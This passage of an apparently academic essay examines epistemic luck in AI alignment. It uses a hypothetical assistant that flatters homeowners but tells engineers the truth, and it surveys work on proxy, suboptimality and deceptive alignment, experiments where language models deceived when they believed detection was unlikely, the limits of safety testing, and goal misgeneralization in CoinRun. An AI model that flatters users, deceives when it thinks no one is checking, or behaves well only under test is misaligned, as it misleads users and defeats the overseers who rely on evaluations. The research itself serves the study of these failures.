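Vandenburgh also suggests a rule for deciding which errors are near. An error is a nearby possibility if its probability, given what the model has just said, is above some threshold. Suppose that half of all walls are load-bearing, that the assistant tells every homeowner his wall can go, and that it tells every engineer the truth. If homeowners make up a share q of the users, the share of its "it can go" answers that are false is

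(q × ½) / (q + (1 − q) × ½) = q / (1 + q)

If no users are homeowners, none of these answers is false. If 1% of users are homeowners, about 1% of the answers are false, and if 90% are homeowners, about 47% of the answers are false. With a threshold of 5% false answers, the same true answer to the same engineer would be safe when 1% of users are homeowners and lucky when 90% are.

Pritchard's account counts more cases as lucky, because on his view an improbable event, such as a lottery win, can still be a close possibility. If users arrive in random order, a single homeowner among a thousand engineers might have been the next to ask. So the answers the engineers get may be slightly lucky even when nearly all of the assistant's users are engineers. The comparison with ordinary barn country holds best when every user is an engineer.

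### Whether a model that seeks approval has the relevant ability

A success involves environmental luck only if it comes from ability. One might object that the assistant's only ability is winning approval, and that its true answers are by-products. Then none of its true answers, including the one it gave the engineer, would come from the relevant ability, so it could never have environmental luck.

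Suppose an accountant keeps honest books only for clients who hire auditors. Those clients' accounts are accurate because he is excellent at arithmetic, though the clients are lucky to be among those he serves honestly. He lacks a different ability, which is to keep accurate books for whoever hires him, and a client without an auditor should not trust him.

The assistant is like the accountant. To please the engineer, it had to work out whether the wall was load-bearing, and its skill at doing so explains why the answer was right. Pritchard credits Henry for much the same reason. As García Rodríguez argued about Henry, the verdict depends on which ability we are judging. The assistant's luck is environmental if we are judging its skill at assessing walls. But it lacks the ability to tell people the truth whether or not they want to hear it, so none of its successes can be due to that ability.

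The objection has more force against a less capable assistant. Suppose it has learned that engineers like cautious wording and references to span tables, and it produces these without working anything out. If it correctly tells an engineer that her wall can be removed, its answer is true by accident, as the homeowner's was. Training with engineers would tend to weed out such an assistant, because they would mark down its false answers, but training with homeowners might not. So we cannot assume that a true answer to a lone engineer came from skill just because she could check it.

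A model's own explanation may not settle the matter either. In one of Chacón Sartori's experiments, a language model recommended vectorization, a change that lets a processor handle several numbers at once. It predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. The model was lucky if we judge it by its explanation, but if it was following a sound rule of thumb from its training text, that rule explains the success and the wrong explanation played no part.

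Sometimes an answer is true because the facts change to fit it. Pritchard imagines a helpful demon who changes the world to match whatever a person believes. The beliefs are perfectly safe, but the believer gets no credit for them. Flattery could work similarly. If the assistant tells a shopkeeper that his shop will do well, he may be so encouraged that he works every evening until it does. The pleasing answer would then be true because the assistant gave it, which is neither an unrelated accident nor skill at judging shops.

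### Vandenburgh's argument about wrong features

Vandenburgh's contrast between the stopped clock and the Covid detector gives a more general reason to doubt the comparison with Henry. The detector's luck is part of its method, which depends on how the patient happened to be positioned, and is not added by the environment.

Vandenburgh compares this to relying on bare statistics. Suppose a court has to decide whether a company is liable for a bus crash, and the only evidence is that the company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would probably be correct, but the figure contains no information about this particular crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it will be right 98% of the time without detecting anything. Vandenburgh puts fake barns in a different category, with distribution shift, because the method there is generally good and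 the problem lies only in the surroundings.

By this reasoning, seeking approval looks like relying on a wrong feature. The answer a homeowner hopes to hear is unrelated to what is holding up his ceiling, so all the assistant's luck would be built into its method.

But people who identify barns also rely on a proxy, the look of a barn. Henry sees only a front wall from the road, and Pritchard describes his belief as based on the appearance of a barn. Appearance is a good guide in most places because few people put up barn fronts without barns behind them. If relying on a regularity like that makes a method depend on luck, then nearly everything we learn by looking depends on luck.

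Vandenburgh's discussion of *causal shortcuts* offers a way to distinguish the cases. A shortcut is a feature that tends to accompany the thing of interest but has no causal connection with it. The space above a patient's shoulders in an image is a shortcut for detecting Covid, because Covid does not affect it, whereas a barn looks like a barn because it is one. The difference is real, but whether approval is a shortcut depends on the user, even when the assistant is the same. The engineer approves of an answer because she has checked it and it is true. The homeowner's approval is a shortcut, because he approves of an answer when it is what he hoped to hear.

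One test for shortcuts is to change the thing of interest and keep everything else the same. If a model correctly identifies a gull over water, researchers can put a warbler against the same background and see whether the model still labels the image a gull. Here, the equivalent test is to change the wall and keep the user and his hopes the same. The assistant will give the homeowner the same answer whether or not the wall is load-bearing, but its answer to the engineer will depend on the wall.

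The test has to look at the final answer, because a model can use an irrelevant feature without any harm. Vandenburgh gives a small mathematical example. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and suppose a model has to determine x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 whenever z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, then z is 0. If x is 1, then z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. So y affects the calculation, but the model is always right. An assistant could likewise take account of what a user hopes to hear, and break bad news more gently to some people than to others, without ever changing its verdict about the wall.

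### Good behavior from a bad goal and a mistake

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) sorted cases of apparent alignment by how the model's objective relates to the training objective. They considered models that are themselves optimizers, which search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internally represented objective. They call such a model *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but would not reliably do so on future data.

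The most familiar form is *proxy alignment*, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with cleaning robots. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. This keeps the floors clean until the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. They call this *side-effect alignment*, because clean floors are a side effect of pursuing the robot's objective. Another robot's objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors because that is the easiest way to get dust, but it would vacuum the soil out of a potted plant if that were easier. This is *instrumental alignment*, because cleaning is a means to the robot's objective. More generally, a proxy-aligned model may pursue some third thing that advances both its own objective and the intended one. The assistant that serves only engineers is instrumentally aligned, since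 giving true answers is its means of getting approval.

In *approximate alignment*, the model's objective is right except for errors in how the model represents it. For example, an assistant might aim at truth but have a slightly wrong idea of when a vague statement counts as true.

In *suboptimality alignment*, the model behaves well because it makes a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists. It cleans diligently because it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist, and it will stop once it learns that the dirt still exists.

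The robot's luck is intervening in that its bad goal and its false belief cancel out, as the two gusts of wind do for Archie. But the robot's mistake could keep it cleaning for years, whereas a gust lasts only a moment, so intervening luck is not always short-lived. How long it lasts depends on what would correct the mistake, and a robot that gets better at understanding the world is likely to correct it sooner. The mistake is also not entirely an accident, because training favors a model whose errors lead to high scores.

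The approval-seeking assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose only engineers used it during training, and it correctly learned that its users check its answers. When the company opens it to the public, that belief becomes false, but the assistant still tells the truth to homeowners who would rather hear something else. Its developers may conclude that it stays honest in wider use. Then it works out, from how homeowners write or what they say about earlier answers, that they rarely check. It starts to flatter them, even though its goal and its users are the same as they were the day before.

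Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because it has inferred that doing so will serve some other goal. The model matches its behavior to the training objective on purpose, so luck does not explain the good behavior. The separating cases are those in which the model infers that behaving well will no longer serve its goal.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give a mathematical model of good conduct that depends on a belief. An agent can act honestly for a certain payoff, or deceive for a larger one and risk a heavy penalty if someone detects it. In the version they tested, honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100, and detected deception cost 100. If p is the chance of detection, deception earns more on average when

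100(1 − p) − 100p > 10

which is true when p is less than 0.45.

An agent that always acts honestly never finds out how likely detection is. Suppose it considers any chance from 10% to 60% possible and happens to settle on a figure near the top of that range. It will stay honest and never test that belief. It could just as easily have settled on a low figure, which would have made deception look worthwhile. Xu and colleagues call this *brittle alignment*. If the agent does try deception, the result depends on the true chance of detection. The agent learns that honesty was better if that chance is above 45%. Otherwise, it learns that deception is worthwhile and can keep deceiving indefinitely.

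This is close to suboptimality alignment when the true risk is low, because only a mistaken belief then keeps the agent honest. When the true risk is high, the agent's pessimism leads it to the right conclusion, but it is still lucky to have formed that belief.

Xu and colleagues contrast this with *robust safety*, in which the agent cannot believe that the risk is below 45%, so it stays honest even if nobody is watching. Its honesty could not easily fail, but that is because it cannot learn when the risk is lower rather than because it values honesty. The agent resembles True Temp, who is safe from error but not through ability.

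To test the theory, the researchers had language models from six families play this game for 50 rounds at a time, with prompts that gave them different beliefs about the risk. Models prompted to believe that the chance of detection was between 0 and 10% deceived nearly every time, even as the real chance approached 100%. Those prompted to believe that it was at least 90% almost never deceived, even when the real chance was zero. Models given a range of 10% to 60% deceived at intermediate rates, which fell as the real risk rose but often did not reach zero even when that risk was above 45%. Because the beliefs came from a prompt, the results may show how closely models follow instructions more than how they would act on beliefs acquired in training.

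### A wrong concept or a lucky balance

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two other ways a goal can go wrong. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 essay, he imagines two AIs that seem, during training, to be trying to make people happy by telling jokes, buying flowers and listening to people's troubles. One is pursuing something it represents as happiness, but its concept of happiness is wrong. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. The other never pursued happiness, even a mistaken version of it. It had a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance out in training so that it made people happy. That balance changes when the AI's situation and abilities change.

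Soares thinks the two problems need different solutions. Developers have to make the first AI's concept match theirs, even in extreme situations that never came up in training. They have to get the second AI to care about one concept at all. He thinks "misgeneralization" is a misleading name for both problems, especially the second. Humans who invented condoms were never pursuing the goal of spreading their genes, so they had not misunderstood it.

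The assistant could have either problem. It might aim at truth but take a true answer to be one that no user can refute. That would serve the engineers well until somebody asked a question that nobody could check. Or it might want approval, short conversations and few complaints, and have found that with engineers only a true answer got it all three. If it then came to care slightly more about short conversations, it could skip the calculation and guess. The separating cases would be nearer than with the first problem, because more kinds of change could upset the balance among its aims.

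Several readers questioned the distinction in comments on the essay. One saw the wrong concept as a special case of the balance, since the AI has the wrong goal in both. Another would call the wrong concept misspecification, because an AI that makes people happy in an unintended way is still doing what training rewarded. A third tried to connect the two cases to Hubinger and colleagues' classes. This reader thought the lucky balance looked like side-effect alignment, but found the wrong concept harder to place because it seemed to matter whether people drugged in cells are really happy. Others defended the word "misgeneralization", arguing that programmers commonly say their software did the wrong thing when it did not do what they intended.

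The line between one wrong goal and a mixture of goals is probably blurry, but Soares's main worry does not depend on where it falls. Soares thinks a smarter AI will probably understand what we mean by happiness, but points out that it may still pursue something else. Better understanding therefore may not prevent these problems, though people sometimes assume it will. The approval-seeking assistant, for example, will give engineers better answers as it learns more about buildings, but it will also get better at flattery as it learns more about people.

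### Luck in acquiring the right goal

So far the assistant's goal has been fixed, and luck has affected only the assistant's behavior. Luck can also affect which goal a model acquires. These two kinds of luck differ, as Carter's situational and veritic luck do, in what we hold fixed. We can hold the developers' methods fixed and ask how often a new training run would produce the intended goal, or hold the trained model fixed and ask how often it would behave well with other users.

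Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think that acquiring the intended goal would take luck. A training environment might contain a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. If developers reward the model when the lamp lights up, a model that wants the lamp on and a model that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The timing of the reward is evidence that the lamp is what matters, but both models earn the same score. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when many objectives fit the training data equally well, most models that score highly will pursue one that nobody intended.

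Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favor some goals over others, particularly proxies that save the model work, rather than pick at random from all the goals that fit. In their analogy with evolution, a child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly lower her chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain is much easier. Similarly, an assistant can often tell more easily what a user hopes to hear than whether a wall is load-bearing. If training does favor such proxies, a model that ends up with one has not had bad luck, because that was the likely result. A model that ends up with the intended goal has been luckier than it would have been if training had picked at random. These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory yet explains when pseudo-alignment occurs.

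Xu and colleagues show how chance early in learning can have lasting effects. In another of their models, an agent that wants approval chooses between agreeing with users and being honest. Users approve of agreement with probability a and of honesty with probability h. The agent makes the mistake of treating agreement and honesty as opposites. If it thinks that agreement wins approval with probability t, it assumes that honesty does so with probability 1 − t. When it agrees with users in a share f of its answers, the value of t that best fits its experience is

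t = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

and it prefers to agree whenever t is greater than 0.5.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An agent that could estimate the two rates separately would learn to be honest. But for this agent, t is 0.6 if it always agrees and 0.2 if it is always honest, so it keeps whichever habit it has. The tipping point is at f = 0.75. Two copies of the agent with the same goal and the same users could settle into opposite habits because one happened to agree with users more at the start. Honesty is the only stable outcome when users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

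The same six families of language models behaved roughly as this theory predicts. They rarely flattered users when honesty usually won approval and agreement usually did not. When both usually won approval, the results varied widely from one run to another. When neither usually did, the models kept switching between honesty and agreement.

Engineers who approve only of true answers put the agent in the region where it is sure to become honest. But the agent's goal was always approval, and the engineers taught it how to win theirs. Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of safety is brittle, because the agent may start to flatter again in any new setting where people reward it differently.

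Suppose two companies train assistants with the same engineers, and one assistant learns to seek truth while the other learns to seek approval. Both may get the same ratings. The company whose assistant seeks truth may have been lucky in training, as Emma was lucky to have her professor, but it needs no more luck when homeowners start using the assistant. The other company's assistant will tell homeowners the truth only when they want to hear it, or while it mistakes them for engineers.

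## What a clean test record can rule out

Developers usually have to infer what produced a model's behavior from a record of that behavior. A long run of good behavior is strong evidence against some explanations but no evidence against others.

Suppose that half of all walls are load-bearing, and the approval-seeking assistant tells ten homeowners in ten different towns that their walls can go. Each answer has an even chance of being true, so the chance that all ten are true is

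(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001

If all ten do turn out to be true, we should doubt that a separate accident explains each one.

When only engineers use the assistant, its answers are always true, and they could stay true for years. An assistant that sought the truth instead of a proxy would produce the same record. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first, and an unbroken record has a probability of 1 under both. Someone who began by thinking the two goals equally likely should still think so after a million true answers.

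So a long clean record is normally evidence against intervening luck but not against environmental luck. The exception is when accidents share a cause. If the ten homeowners all live on one estate, where the builder put a steel beam above every kitchen, all ten floors will hold. This is still intervening luck, but it will last as long as the assistant's users live on that estate.

Systematic errors can also cancel each other out for a long time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. Their forecasts had errors because past conversations differed from future ones and because the test setup differed from the live product. These two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. A forecast that is accurate for this reason will stay accurate while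 both errors persist, but fixing only one may make it worse.

### The rule of three

Most models fail more than never but much less than half the time. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could be before a clean record becomes surprising, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

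After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials with no failures, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, since that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

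Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same caution applies to AI models, because if graders can't recognize a false answer, they will record no failures however often the assistant flatters.

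Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without failing:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
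| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur uses these figures both to defend such tests and to criticize them. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run on 520 prompts favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. But if it fails either once in 10,000 cases or once in 20,000, the same clean run favors the lower rate by only about 1.03 to 1. A single failure would then be much better evidence, favoring the higher rate by nearly 2 to 1.

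The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't, because developers write many variations on a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of about 0.34% instead of 0.1%, though Kaur warns that combining the two formulas is only an approximation.

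Showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of test runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails at most once in a billion runs.

### When the test cases differ from the cases in use

The rule of three limits the failure rate only for situations like those in the test. Suppose a model that always follows its proxy passes 3,000 tests drawn from a training distribution with no separating cases. The rule's upper limit of 0.1% is correct for that distribution, where the model never fails. If separating cases make up 5% of the situations it meets in use, its failure rate there will be 5%, which is 50 times the limit.

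Kaur shows that the gap between a model's failure rates in testing and in use can be arbitrarily large, because its failures may all occur on inputs that almost never come up in testing and almost always come up in use. A clean test therefore sets no limit on failures in use unless we assume something about how test inputs relate to real ones. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most real queries are harmless, however, so this does not show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks.

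Even when the training distribution does contain separating cases, a sample may miss them. If they make up 1 in 10,000 situations, the chance that 10,000 samples contain none is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Collecting more samples solves this problem, but it does not help if the distribution has no separating cases to find.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, treats both problems with one formula. One of the examples is a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely on dry roads, and that someone then buys in a region where it snows all winter. Let ε be the share of dangerous situations in testing, δ their share in use, m the number of tests, and L the extra loss when an unsafe model meets a dangerous situation. The safe and unsafe models behave identically everywhere else. Then however cleverly a tester estimates the average loss in use from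 a random sample of tests, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, δ at 5%, L at 1 and 1,000 tests, the minimum error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is large when the true failure rate is either zero or 5%. More tests shrink the last factor and so lower the minimum error. But if ε is zero, the last factor is always 1, and the minimum stays at 1.25 points after any number of tests.

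One remedy is to test on the situations the model will meet. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. Yet for one model, GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was in estimating how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the test setup did not match the live product.

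Past conversations are also a poor guide when people start using a model for new things. Matching the test to real use does not make rare failures easier to find. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also describes this trade-off. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance is a little under 10%.

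Testers need far fewer runs if they know where failures are likely. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, concentrating on a suspect region that makes up a share w of all inputs reduces the runs needed to w times the original number. If the region is a thousandth of all inputs, three billion runs become three million. Kaur similarly argues that a test needs fewer trials when it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones well. If an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and an acceptable model fails it 10% of the time, a single pass favors the acceptable model by 9 to 1. With ordinary prompts that the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the acceptable model 0.05% of the time, testers would need about 4,400 clean trials to get as much evidence.

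A model that always follows the proxy is certain to fail a separating case, so one test with a homeowner who hopes for bad advice can reveal more than a million tests with engineers. But to design such a test, developers have to guess what the proxy might be.

### A bound on errors in a new setting

How much worse a model can do in a new setting depends on how different the setting is. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked this out for models that give yes-or-no answers. They call the setting that supplies the training data the source, S, and the setting of use the target, T. For every model h in the class H of models that training could produce,

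ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms are:

- ε_T(h), the share of wrong answers that h gives in the target.
- ε_S(h), the share of wrong answers that h gives in the source.
- d(S, T), the divergence between the settings. For any two models in H, we take the share of source cases in which they disagree and the share of target cases in which they disagree, and find the difference. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.
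- λ, the source error plus the target error of whichever single model in H makes this sum smallest.

If developers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence is closely related to separating cases. Suppose H contains only two models, one with the intended goal and one that follows the proxy. They never disagree in the source, but they disagree in 5% of target cases. The divergence is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The model with the intended goal is always right in both settings, so λ is zero, and the proxy model makes no errors in the source. The bound is therefore

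0 + ½ × 0.1 + 0 = 5%

which is exactly how often the proxy model fails. The bound is also 5% for the model with the intended goal, which never fails. It limits the damage that a proxy could do without identifying which model has one.

Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabeled examples, so they need to know what kinds of questions homeowners ask but not the right answers. Estimating λ is harder because it depends on errors in the target. Suppose the company starts selling the assistant in a second country where builders use different materials, so that the same description fits a load-bearing wall there but not in the first country. No single model that relies on such descriptions will be right in both countries, so λ is large, and a good record in the first country gives little reason to expect good answers in the second.

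The bound is also less useful for the models that worry people most. A more flexible class H is more likely to contain two models that agree in the source and disagree nearly everywhere in the target. The bound may then allow an error rate of 100%. Grote, Genin and Sullivan say in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that developers increasingly search classes of functions with no limit on their flexibility, for which classical learning theory offers no interesting guarantees.

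### Why behavior fits more than one goal

We might hope to infer a model's goal from its behavior and use it to predict what the model will do in any situation, instead of estimating how often it will fail. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.

The girl on the school run shows why this is difficult. The first reward function below values crossing on green, and the second values crossing with the adults:

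| Situation | Occurs on the old street? | Reward for crossing, if she follows the light | Reward for crossing, if she follows the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, adults cross | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Red, adults wait | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Red, adults cross | No | −1 | 1 |

Her behavior on the old street fits both columns, and it would still fit if the last row contained a thousand or minus a thousand, because nothing she does there depends on that row. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove results of this kind for several sorts of data. Even unlimited data often fits more than one reward function, and the rewards for events that cannot happen in the observed setting can take any value.

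Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in a column doesn't change her choices on any street. Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity matters only when the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended application. The two columns lead to the same results if she stays on the old street, so her parents can safely leave the question open until they plan to move.

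More tests in the same setting would not show whether a model is pursuing the intended goal or a proxy, but tests in different settings might. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of an agent's best strategy in one environment does not determine its rewards. We could determine them, apart from a constant added to every reward, if we also knew its best strategy in a second environment where its actions have sufficiently different effects, or how it would act if it cared more or less about the future.

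These results assume that the agent has a reward function and pursues it well. A language model may not fit that description, for instance if it has the shifting mixture of aims that Soares describes. Even if it does, the ambiguity remains. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that several reward functions can produce the same outputs from a language model, and suggests that developers identify all the functions that fit those outputs instead of picking one. They could then try to limit the probability of harmful actions across the entire set. How much ambiguity a change of setting adds is an open question.

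Varied tests may not be enough if a model can tell when it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, in that case, good behavior in a finite number of tests does not show which goal the model has. Every situation the testers observe is a test, so they never see what the model does when it is not being tested.

### Whether a fixed test set can give knowledge

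Machine learning researchers usually set aside some of their data before training and test the finished model on it. Grote and colleagues explain that, before anyone draws the test examples, there is a high probability that the model's success rate on them will be close to its accuracy on future examples from the same distribution. The examples actually drawn may still be unrepresentative.

The guarantee also assumes that developers use the test set only once. Suppose they build 20 models that each fail once in 1,000 cases, and test each one 3,000 times. Each model has a 5% chance of a clean record, but if the models' failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass every test. If the developers choose that model for its clean record and then cite the record when they release it, they are citing a lucky result, because the model fails as often as the other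 19.

*Epistemic limits of passive data collection in complex social systems* (Nickel, 2024) examines whether we can know a model's quality from data people happened to leave behind, such as film ratings. Nickel considers every possible world that fits the data and some modest assumptions. A test is valid only if its estimate of the model's error is close to the true error in nearly all of these worlds.

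Most people rate only a few films, and most films get few ratings. Nickel represents tastes as a table of users and films, and measures the table's complexity by its rank, roughly the number of separate traits needed to explain everyone's preferences. If the rank is k and some users or films have fewer than k ratings, the known ratings don't determine all the missing ones. Nickel constructed 100 complete tables of rank 50 that all matched the known ratings in a standard dataset almost exactly. On the missing ratings, two of these tables typically differed by between 23% and 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. Since any of the tables could be the true one, a model's score on known ratings is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. Collecting more data of the same kind would be a very inefficient remedy, because most new ratings would be for films that already have many.

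Nickel's standard is stricter than the safety condition, which concerns only nearby worlds, so someone who finds most of the 100 tables far-fetched may not be troubled by them. Nickel replies that an assumption strong enough to exclude them would itself need support, and that using the same test to justify it would be circular. But Nickel accepts that testing works when the examples are a large random sample of the cases that matter, and recommends collecting data specifically to fill the gaps.

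Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, press the point about circularity further. A model generalizes from its training examples, but its developers also generalize when they assume that the next setting will resemble the last. They might support this assumption by pointing out that it has usually held before, but that argument already takes for granted that the future will resemble the past. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that we cannot justify claims that a model will be reliable in changing conditions. They propose justifying the choice of a method as the best available, using a strategy from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that gives more weight to methods with better records. With m methods and n rounds of predictions, this strategy's success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

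1.78 × √(ln m / n)

No matter how conditions change, the shortfall with ten methods and 1,000 rounds is at most about 8.5 percentage points, and it shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue. But the best method may still be bad, and the strategy responds to a change only after it causes mistakes. It would shift weight away from the approval-seeking assistant only after homeowners had begun to receive false answers.

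Defenders of reliability reply that we can be justified in trusting a model in some circumstances even if it doesn't work in all of them. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who holds that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, provided the range is wide enough that the connection between input and output is not an accident. On this view, an engineer could be justified in believing the assistant while only engineers use it, though Vandenburgh would also require it to rely on the right features.

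*Computational reliabilism* is a broader defense. Its supporters say we are justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs if there are also safeguards, such as testing it in varied settings and having experts judge whether to trust it. Grote and colleagues worry that this presupposes what it should explain. Experts can vouch for a model only if their field already has sound standards for using one, and people still disagree about those standards in areas such as medicine and criminal justice.

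The two sides disagree less once we specify the range of situations. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as staying stable, within a given tolerance, under particular changes, so it makes no sense to call a model robust without saying which changes it is robust to. Their example is a model that, during development, diagnosed eye disease as well as specialists did, but could not grade many of the images taken in poor light in Thai clinics.

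The assistant's developers could likewise be justified in saying that it tells engineers the truth. To say that at most 1% of its answers to homeowners are false, they would need, by the rule of three, about 300 answers to randomly chosen homeowners, none of them false, and answers to engineers would not count toward that total.

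## Experiments with game-playing agents and small models

In a video game, researchers can control exactly how often a proxy and the intended goal require the same actions. They can make those actions the same in every training level and different in testing, then observe how the program behaves. The first experiments of this kind on goal misgeneralization used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

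### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent starts at the left of each level and sees only the screen image. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The 100,000 computer-generated training levels had different obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

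The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin. The result held across training runs with different random starting points.

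CoinRun can show both kinds of luck. In the training levels, the agent's skill at running and jumping takes it to the coin, which the level generator always puts at the end of the level. Since no nearby levels have the coin elsewhere, the agent is like a driver in ordinary barn country. Suppose a tester now mixes in levels with moved coins. An agent that happens to get one of the old levels succeeds just as skillfully as before, but it could easily have got a different level and failed. Its luck is now environmental, like Henry's among the fake barns.

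In some levels, the moved coin happens to lie on the agent's route, and the agent runs into it. This is intervening luck, because the coin's random position did not affect the agent's route.

Researchers can make the coin invisible to find out how many successes are accidents of this sort. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not it could see the moved coin, so its successes seem to have been accidental. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so some of their successes may have depended on seeing it. The two teams used different training algorithms and network designs, which could explain the difference.

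But making the coin invisible does not separate the two kinds of luck, because an agent that always runs right will also collect an invisible coin at the end of an old level. To tell them apart, we have to ask why the coin was on the agent's route. A rule put it there in the old levels, but it was there by chance in the new ones.

The agent's behavior fit the proxy "move right," but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall beside the coin. To check, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But another part of the agent, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned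 different proxies. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in testing even if the cheese was somewhere else. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training helped. But the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which shows that a proxy can survive training in which it is sometimes wrong.

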